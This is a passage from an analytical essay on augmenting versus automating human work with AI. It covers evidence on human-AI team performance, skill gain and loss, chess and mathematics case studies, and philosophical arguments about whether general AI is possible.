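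If developers followed the workers' preferences in the survey, they would build fewer unwanted automations, but they would also do more research on tasks that workers want automated but AI cannot yet do.

### Two uses of one model

The same finished model can serve both aims. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, counts a conversation as augmentation when the person collaborates with the model and as automation when the person delegates to it. ZDNet Korea reported that augmentation made up 51.7% of use in the January 2026 edition. That edition covered a million conversations in the consumer app and a million requests through the programming interface that businesses use, all from November 2025. According to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*, collaboration was more common in the app, while businesses using the programming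 interface more often automated.

The split shows that the setting matters a lot. A person in a chat window can reply and correct the model, but a company that sends thousands of invoices through a program has nobody in the conversation to do so. This doesn't mean the model was equally good at both, because people may have delegated only the tasks they expected it to finish alone.

The June 2026 edition added a survey of about 9,700 users. Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* reports that people collaborated more than they delegated on tasks from better-paid occupations. According to The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, 68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's categories don't measure learning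 either. Someone who asks for six revisions of an essay counts as collaborating, even if they learn nothing about its subject.

### What the goal adds and drops

Pretraining would stay much the same. An assistant for mathematicians, lawyers or programmers needs the same broad knowledge and reasoning as an autonomous system, and collaboration training can do little without them, as Llama's maths scores show. The main addition to the data would be better records of how professionals work, which companies are already collecting for automation.

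The larger changes would come in post-training, where developers would reward models for asking useful questions, pausing when there is a real choice to make, and giving short explanations that people can check. Many of these skills would improve autonomous agents too. *Toward Collaborative AI* (Rathnayake, 2026) reviews agents in six fields and finds that they often carry out tasks competently but struggle to judge when to act, pause, change strategy or involve a person. An agent that works alone for a day needs that judgement at least as much as one that works beside somebody, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

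A laboratory devoted to augmentation could drop much of the training for long unsupervised work, which would substantially limit what its models could do alone, at least for a while. Auto-GPT, built before developers trained models to act, could finish little on its own. But somebody with access to the model could add the missing training later at far less cost than building a model from the start. The laboratory would also want to keep some of this training, since an assistant that needs approval for every search or calculation gives its user little time to think.

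Skills that improve the user are the least useful for automation. A tutor that gives a hint instead of the answer is slower and scores worse on tests of finished work, so developers are unlikely to train models to give hints unless somebody measures what users can do afterwards.

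## Do people still add anything as AI systems get stronger?

An AI system that works well with people may still do better without them. Suppose a person answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, including half of those an AI gets wrong. The AI answers first, and the person either accepts its answer or replaces it with their own. The table divides every 100 questions by who is right, first for an AI that answers 70% correctly and then for a stronger one that answers 95% correctly. Both of the person's figures stay the same for the stronger AI.

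| Who is right | AI at 70% | AI at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 57.5 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 37.5 |
| Only the person | 15 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 15 | 2.5 |

The person can change the score only when exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of useful corrections the person makes, out of the 15 available, and *f* the share of harmful overrides, out of the 25 correct answers they could spoil. The team then scores

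70 + 15*d* − 25*f*.

If the person makes 60% of the possible useful corrections (*d*) and 20% of the possible harmful overrides (*f*), the team gets 70 + 9 − 5 = 74%, which is better than either alone. With the stronger AI, the formula becomes 95 + 2.5*d* − 37.5*f*, so the same rates give 95 + 1.5 − 7.5 = 89%, six points worse than the AI alone.

The person knows as much as before and spots mistakes just as well, but the stronger AI leaves few mistakes to fix and many correct answers that the person could wrongly override. With the weaker AI, someone who makes 60% of the useful corrections improves accuracy if they override fewer than 36% of the correct answers they disagree with. With the stronger AI, they have to override fewer than 4%. Even perfect judgement would add only 2.5 points, compared with 15 before. The bottleneck argument was about the time a person takes, but here the person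 can also lower accuracy.

The model leaves out two ways a person could still help. The person may do some parts of the task better than the AI, and should then do those parts instead of reviewing the AI's answers. Some errors may also do more harm than others. When the person fixes 1.5 errors and introduces 7.5, as in the second case, their involvement still helps overall if the errors they fix are, on average, more than five times as harmful as the ones they introduce. A doctor who catches the occasional fatal mistake could easily meet that condition.

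The model also shows why studies of teams need to ask separately whether the team beats the person, whether it beats the AI, and whether the person becomes more able. The team beats the person by 14 points with the weaker AI and by 29 with the stronger one, but it beats the AI only with the weaker AI. A study that compared the team only with the person would therefore find a larger gain with the stronger AI, even though the person makes the team worse than that AI alone. The model doesn't address the third question because it holds the person at 60% throughout.

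### What experiments on teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But teams scored 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

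The results depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments shows this on different tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time both in judging whether hotel reviews were fake and in identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%.

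If the team could only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, people must have been right about at least 17 of every 27 birds the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. The model produces a loss even without this assumption, because a weaker person with equally good judgement has more chances to replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Both effects probably contribute.

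In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference on average. Combining people and AI looked more promising for creative tasks, such as writing, than for choosing from fixed options. But creative tasks made up only about a tenth of the results, and the gain over the better of the two working alone was not statistically significant.

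The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, which gave them 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers by late October 2026. Teams beat people working alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that people have become a bigger hindrance. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, and a second AI agent checked more.

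Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most researchers still test whether AI helps people, not whether the people were needed. Peer review also takes time, so many of these experiments must have used models much weaker than those of late 2026. But Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, and researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit it, but the model predicts the same for tasks with parts that people do better.

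Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the pessimistic average partly reflects how researchers run experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included a condition with such feedback. People who never learn the right answers cannot discover when the AI is unreliable, whereas doctors and weather forecasters often eventually learn whether they were right.

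Studies with feedback tended to show a small gain over the better partner (0.12), and those without it a small loss (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, studies with feedback showed a gain of 0.30 and those without it a loss of 0.31. That gain is based on only 24 comparisons, and no study in the set varied feedback at random.

Feedback could raise a team's score by lowering *f*, the share of harmful overrides. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals about its performance. For someone working with the 95% AI, however, nearly all the benefit of learning comes from overriding it less. A perfectly trained reviewer would accept almost everything, so an employer would question paying for the review.

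These analyses leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, because there would be no solo score to compare against. The programming problems that Luo and colleagues designed come close to being such tasks.

### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that came to outplay them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1998, Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. A month later, they played a match in León with a computer available to each of them, and drew 3–3. The computers had removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation, so strategy and skill at using the computer decided the games.

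"Freestyle" chess tournaments, which began in 2005, let players consult any person or program. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the first one, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov later concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a poor one. The amateurs were skilled at comparing programs, noticing where they disagreed, and having them analyze those positions more deeply. Strong teams of people and programs also beat powerful chess computers playing alone, because programs of that time calculated very well but often misjudged long-term plans. This matches the first case in the worked model, where the person is right in many of the situations where the machine is wrong.

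The advantage of human-computer teams over chess programs playing alone seems to have shrunk within a decade. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event teams won 53 games and unaided programs 42, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Programs then improved at long-term judgement, which people had contributed to the teams. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, excelled at it in 2017, and Stockfish, the leading conventional program, added a neural network in 2020. The best programs are now rated above 3,500 on computer lists, while no person has ever reached 2,900.

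People still compete with computer help in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose each move and the international federation permits programs. In recent world championship finals, nearly every game has been a draw. One explanation is that the players no longer add anything, since they all pass on much the same moves. Another is that perfect play leads to a draw, so even a player who improved on the program would have no way to show it. The results alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a player who consistently overrode a modern program on instinct would lose.

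Amodei had chess in mind when he predicted that the "centaur phase" of software engineering, when a person working with an AI outperforms the AI alone, might be very brief. In chess, this phase lasted perhaps 15 years after Deep Blue. It may also be short in other fields that, like chess, have one clear goal and complete information, but most work is less well defined. A company using a coding agent may change its mind about what it wants, and the agent cannot learn that from its own calculations.

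### Programmers and doctors

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even so, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, as *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that reviews evidence on AI and thinking, points out.

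The trial is good evidence about those tools and developers, and about how poorly people judge their own speed, but weak evidence about today's agents. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. This time, the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

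METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Developers were therefore leaving out the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some developers away, and those who ran several agents at once had trouble judging how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but cannot say by how much.

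Both trials compared developers who could use AI with developers who could not. Neither measured what the AI would have achieved alone, so even a large, precisely measured speed-up would not show that the developer was still needed. METR also did not test whether the developers could still program well unaided. Their reluctance to work without AI is a sign of habit and convenience. One compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which describes an inconvenience rather than a lost skill.

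In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could request information from the patient's record and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

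The study did not test physicians working with the system, so it cannot show whether they would have improved its diagnoses or spoiled them, but the worked model gives a reason for concern. Suppose the physicians were right on half of the hard cases that the system got wrong, which is probably generous. They could then correct 8.5 diagnoses in every 100 and spoil 55.5. With the same habits as before (*d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2), the team would get 77% right, six points below the system alone but more than twice the physicians' own score.

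A hospital might still want the physicians. Simulated cases come with the findings already listed, but in a real patient somebody has to notice them, such as a slight tremor or an evasive answer about drinking. A physician who examined the patient and left the diagnosis to the system would be dividing the work with it instead of reviewing its answers, and dividing the work did better in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Patients may also want a person to be responsible. But the physician would diagnose less and might gradually become worse at it.

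### Whether people become more able

A human-AI team can outperform the person alone, and even the AI alone, without the person learning anything. Vaccaro and colleagues call any improvement over the person alone "human augmentation", but by that measure someone who copied every answer from a good AI would be highly augmented. To find out whether people have become more able, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

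A 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared three groups among nearly a thousand high school students learning mathematics in Turkey. One group practised with an AI that simply answered their questions, one with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and one without AI. On the practice problems, students with the plain version scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the plain version scored 17% worse, and those who had used the hints scored about the same.

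Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, take the difference between the two versions as a sign that the effect depends on how people use AI. This is right, but even the better version only avoided harm. Its users had a large advantage during practice but none in the exam, so a school that looked only at homework would have badly misjudged both versions.

The same pattern appears when adults learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help finished only slightly faster, a difference that could have been chance, and averaged 50% on a quiz about the work, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants who asked the AI to explain ideas did much better than those who had it write the code. This fits the distinction between transformation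 and outsourcing, though people who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

People can also lose skills they already have. According to Cash and colleagues, physicians performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about 28.4% of patients in the three months before they were given an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have got used to the tool doing part of the looking, rather than forgotten what adenomas look like.

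Cash and colleagues expect the losses to be limited to the skills people hand over. Basic abilities, such as working memory and attention, have proved hard to improve through training, and the researchers think they are probably hard to weaken for the same reason. They don't know what happens over decades, or to people who start handing over their thinking in early childhood. Even if basic abilities survive, Engelbart's aims depend heavily on specific skills, since someone with a good memory who knows no mathematics still can't solve an equation.

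The best evidence that stronger machines can make people more capable comes from games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Quality changed little for decades, then rose after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. *Cognitive Debt* reports that the philosopher Andy Clark gives this as an example of AI widening human thinking, with players exploring neglected strategies instead of just copying the machine.

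Professionals may not use a program during a game, so the improvement had to be in their own play, and it passes Krakauer's removal test. Some of it may be memorised openings, a narrower gain than a better understanding of the game, but the new moves suggest that it isn't all memory. The players also had a strong reason to learn, because their income depends on beating opponents who also play unaided.

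In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people ideas that only a machine had. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that corresponded to particular ways of playing, much as Carter and Nielsen found a direction for boldness in a font model. They kept the ideas that were unusual in human games and that a second AI could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

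The experiment had only four players and no control group, so it can't measure how much AlphaZero's concepts helped. The players may have improved partly by becoming familiar with the kind of puzzle, and AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer. Still, the experiment shows how an AI that no longer needs a human partner can be a good source of concepts for people. In chess, a human working with a program no longer has an advantage over the program alone, but the program has become a better teacher. It seems the answer to the second question can be bad for people while the answer to the third is good, provided somebody wants them to learn.

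### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

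Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives the most precise account of who did what. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which settles a comparable question in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. That argument needs a calculus technique that fails for the whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested making its length the square root of a quantity in the argument, called X.

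Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student and recognised which tools might matter. So he seems to have provided the direction, and Claude most of the difficult steps that followed. But Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, so the evidence for who did what is his own description. As an Anthropic employee, he had some reason to overstate Claude's part, though less reason to understate his own.

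The pair clearly did better than Alpöge would have done alone in the same time, since he had expected the problem to take him decades. But an unaided person might also have managed it. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI, and they were still checking it in late November.

It is harder to judge whether the pair did better than Claude would have done alone. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to tackle the hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to check its approaches, while the people involved did little more than tell it to "believe in itself". It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the same mathematical function, and Anthropic had Alpöge and a colleague examine that result. Claude may have done better in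 November because of Alpöge's idea or because the model had improved. Nobody has reported giving the November model the same problem and the same computing power without his idea.

Other work from the same months shows that people were not always needed. Claude spent eleven days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and Anthropic says people wrote none of the mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. That theorem had already been proved, but in October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a leading conjecture about how hard certain problems are.

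Unlike the person in the worked model, Alpöge proposed an approach and did not have to judge finished answers. Lean did that, far more reliably than any person could. A bad suggestion would have wasted time and computing power but could not have put a false step into the proof. People can therefore keep contributing ideas to mathematics after they are no longer useful as checkers. Those ideas become less valuable, however, as models get better at generating their own and cheaper to run in large numbers.

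Alpöge has not yet learned all he could from the proof. He acknowledged in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. Claude's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it slop. He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and he expected others to simplify it quickly. A version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days.

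The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) in July that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, the team proved the hypothesis before anyone, including its human member, understood the whole proof. Mathematicians already knew the hypothesis was almost certainly true. Terence Tao explained in a March interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that they valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a connection nobody had seen. They can get that benefit only by working through the proof themselves.

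## Are more capable general systems possible?

If nobody can build general AI, some work will always need people, and augmentation is the most that AI research can deliver. General AI could then never make augmentation pointless. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to settle on theoretical grounds whether general AI is possible.

Some of their arguments concern human-like minds, meaning systems that think and behave as people do. Others concern systems that outperform people at most work, however they do it. Only the second kind of system could make a human partner redundant, so an argument that rules out only the first does not resolve the conflict between the two aims.

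### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful argument that such systems are possible. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into premises, so that critics would have to choose which one to reject. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

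1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also assumes in each premise that nothing, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to proceed, stops people or machines from using their abilities. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so someone who thinks that a machine would lack consciousness or real understanding, as the philosopher John Searle did, can accept the whole argument.

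The main argument for the first premise is based on brain emulation. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. A critic who denies that the brain is a machine has to hold that something nonphysical influences it and that engineers could not reproduce this influence. Chalmers is sympathetic to some nonphysical views of consciousness but sees little evidence for this view. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can calculate, but he attributed this to physical processes in the brain, which a different kind of machine might also use.

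The second step is an engineering problem, and its solution is a long way off. In 2024, researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not record how each connection behaves. Chalmers sensibly allows centuries for this step, and the emulation argument gives no reason to expect general AI in any particular decade.

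Chalmers's second argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the beings who asked about it would still find that it had evolved on theirs, so our existence is poor evidence that the process is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that the case for the premise should rest mainly on emulation.

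For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary software and machine learning are usually extendible, but emulation is not, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain still produces an ordinary mind. The emulation argument, which best supports the first premise, therefore gives little direct support to the second. Chalmers replies that emulated researchers who ran faster than people, or worked in large groups, would help find an extendible method.

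The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will pass 100 times the starting level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

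A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. If people could train a teacher better than any existing one, that teacher could train better teachers still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. The parody is a fair objection to Carter and Nielsen's hope that people with better tools would build better tools indefinitely. It is less of a problem for AI research, because engineers can enlarge or redesign a machine, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have.

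However, the conflict between augmentation and general AI depends on the first premise and a modest version of the second, not on the third. A machine slightly better than the best people at most work would make a human partner unnecessary, even if no later machine improved on it.

Chalmers also counts augmented people as AI+ if they become intelligent enough, whether through brain implants or through tools that have become part of their thinking. He expects such people to be at most a first stage, since a biological core limits speed and perhaps design.

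### Whether anyone can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the emulation argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). A computer can run only a mathematical model, and they argue that nobody can write an adequate model of a human mind. They call the solar system a simple system because a few unchanging forces govern its planets. The brain and body form a complex system, which constantly takes in energy, has no fixed boundary and changes how its parts interact. Records of its past behaviour are therefore not representative of its future behaviour. Conversation is one of their main examples, because two people can change the subject, the purpose and even the meaning of a word as they talk.

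The usual reply is that a model can be useful without making exact predictions. Meteorologists cannot forecast whether it will rain in Paris on an afternoon two months from now, but their models produce realistic storms. Similarly, an emulation of a person would only have to produce something that person might have said. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that an approximation may leave out whatever makes a mind work, and nobody will know for certain until someone builds an emulation and tests it.

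If Landgrebe and Smith are right, they have ruled out human-like minds, at least on computers. Their conclusion does not extend to systems that outperform people, because a machine can do a job without modelling the person who used to do it. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating their brains. To exclude general AI in the sense that matters to employers, they also have to show that most work requires a model of a complex system. This is plausible for negotiating a peace treaty, but much less so for preparing accounts.

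Their book, published a few months before ChatGPT was released, argued that machines would not master human language. They can still deny that a fluent chatbot has mastered conversation in their sense, but people now use chatbots for many of the conversations that their argument suggested machines could not have. Their point about unrepresentative records holds up better. A system trained on the past can fail badly when circumstances change, but so can people, whose experience also comes from the past. The practical question is which adapts better.

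### Whether learning is too hard

A second group of critics accepts that thinking may be a kind of computation but argues that nobody could find the right program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

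Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program of limited length that responds as people might, but it only has to do slightly better than choosing responses at random. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, for example, it has to succeed slightly more than 1% of the time. If the task is intractable for her, it should be even harder for real engineers.

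To show that reliable learning from examples is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short program labels every example correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which is true. Earlier work had shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this in general. But a solver with an efficient and reliable way of learning from examples could do it easily, by running the learner and checking whether the resulting program beats a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such way of learning exists.

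The flaw is that the two problems involve different kinds of examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's learner only has to work on human behaviour, while the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern. A learner could therefore succeed on the first and fail on the second. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess, which excludes most of the patterns that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

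Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Nothing in its mathematics refers to people, so someone could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that even learning to separate dark images from bright ones is intractable. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification matters because successful machine learning depends on choosing models that suit the data.

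Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure by hand, including one that scrambles a message with a secret key, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody could learn to predict the scrambled message without the key, but he thinks this limit is uninteresting because another person could not predict it either. If the data include the intermediate steps, the task may become much easier. He accepts that he has not proved human behaviour is learnable. He has shown only that the question remains open and that a proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

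The intractability proof survives the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because it depends on a weaker assumption. The proof assumes that no algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the stronger claim that one of these problems, 3-SAT, takes time that grows exponentially with its size. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm faster than that. OpenAI released its refutation with a machine-checked proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

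An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow. For a problem of size 10,000, one that took 2^√*n* steps would need about 10³⁰ steps, while one that took *n*³ steps would need 10¹². Nobody has refuted the weaker assumption, so the theorem about arbitrary data still stands. The refutation removed one possible reason for thinking that the computation needed for learning must grow almost exponentially. It also shows that an unproved assumption can be false even when many other results rely on it.

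A problem that is hard in general can still be manageable in the cases people care about. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that tools can now often solve or closely approximate practical cases of famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. A proof that the worst case is hard is weak evidence that these practical cases are hard, and human behaviour may be one of them.

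*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an objection that recalls Chalmers's argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable on the usual assumptions, then either those assumptions are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom's point makes the second possibility less implausible. Evolution also took billions of years and did not learn from records of human behaviour. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that human-level cognition is intractable by any route than against the claim that it cannot be learned from examples.

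If van Rooij and colleagues could repair their proof, it would rule out building a human-like mind by learning from examples of what people do, but a laboratory would not have to imitate people to outperform them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying any human games. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of arguments against language models, whatever their wording, amount to claims about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of data. Such claims describe the limits of a method, and researchers can change the method or the data.

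### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to offer a shorter proof that general AI is impossible. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other. Suppose four boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and someone opens three of them and finds a 1 each time. Two of the 16 possible arrangements fit this result, one with a 1 in the last box and one with a 0. A learner who expects the pattern to continue is right in the first arrangement, and a learner who expects it to break is right in the second. The same is true after any other three results, so over all 16 arrangements both learners are right half the time.

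The average counts every arrangement equally, and most possible arrangements have no pattern. But in the real world, objects stay where people leave them, and neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A method that expects such regularities will do much better here than one that does not, although it would do worse in some imaginary worlds. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, whose design makes them especially good at learning from natural images. The theorems do not rule out human-like minds or systems that outperform people. If they did, they would also rule out people, who learn under the same restriction.

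*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that the average score a system is guaranteed to reach, whatever the mixture of tasks, is its score on its worst task. For example, a system that succeeds at 99% of legal tasks, 98% of programming tasks and 5% of laundry-folding tasks would average 5% in a world where every task was folding laundry. The paper concludes that nobody can coherently call a system AGI based on its average performance without specifying the mixture.

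This is slightly too strong, since a system that was good enough at every task would qualify whatever the mixture of tasks. But it is a sound warning about claims for systems with large gaps in their abilities. For the conflict between the two aims, the obvious mixture to consider is the work people are paid to do, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that excels at it.

### Whether general intelligence exists

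In December 2025, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think they are general only because they cannot imagine the problems they are blind to. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that every finite system has to specialise to some extent, because of the no free lunch theorem, but argued that a brain, like a large AI model, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and built the 747.

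LeCun answered by calculating that a brain can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of possible visual tasks. If the optic nerve carries a million signals, each on or off, there are about 10^301,030 possible patterns. A visual task amounts to a yes or no for each pattern, so writing down an arbitrary task takes about 10^301,030 bits. A brain with 100 trillion connections, at 32 bits each, holds about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits.

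The calculation is right, but nearly all of those tasks are random lists of answers that nobody would want. It therefore refutes the idea of universal intelligence, which Hassabis had not defended. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He has also long expected machines to surpass people in every field where people are intelligent. His argument rules out neither kind of system, and if people are narrow specialists, there is plenty of room for systems more capable than they are.

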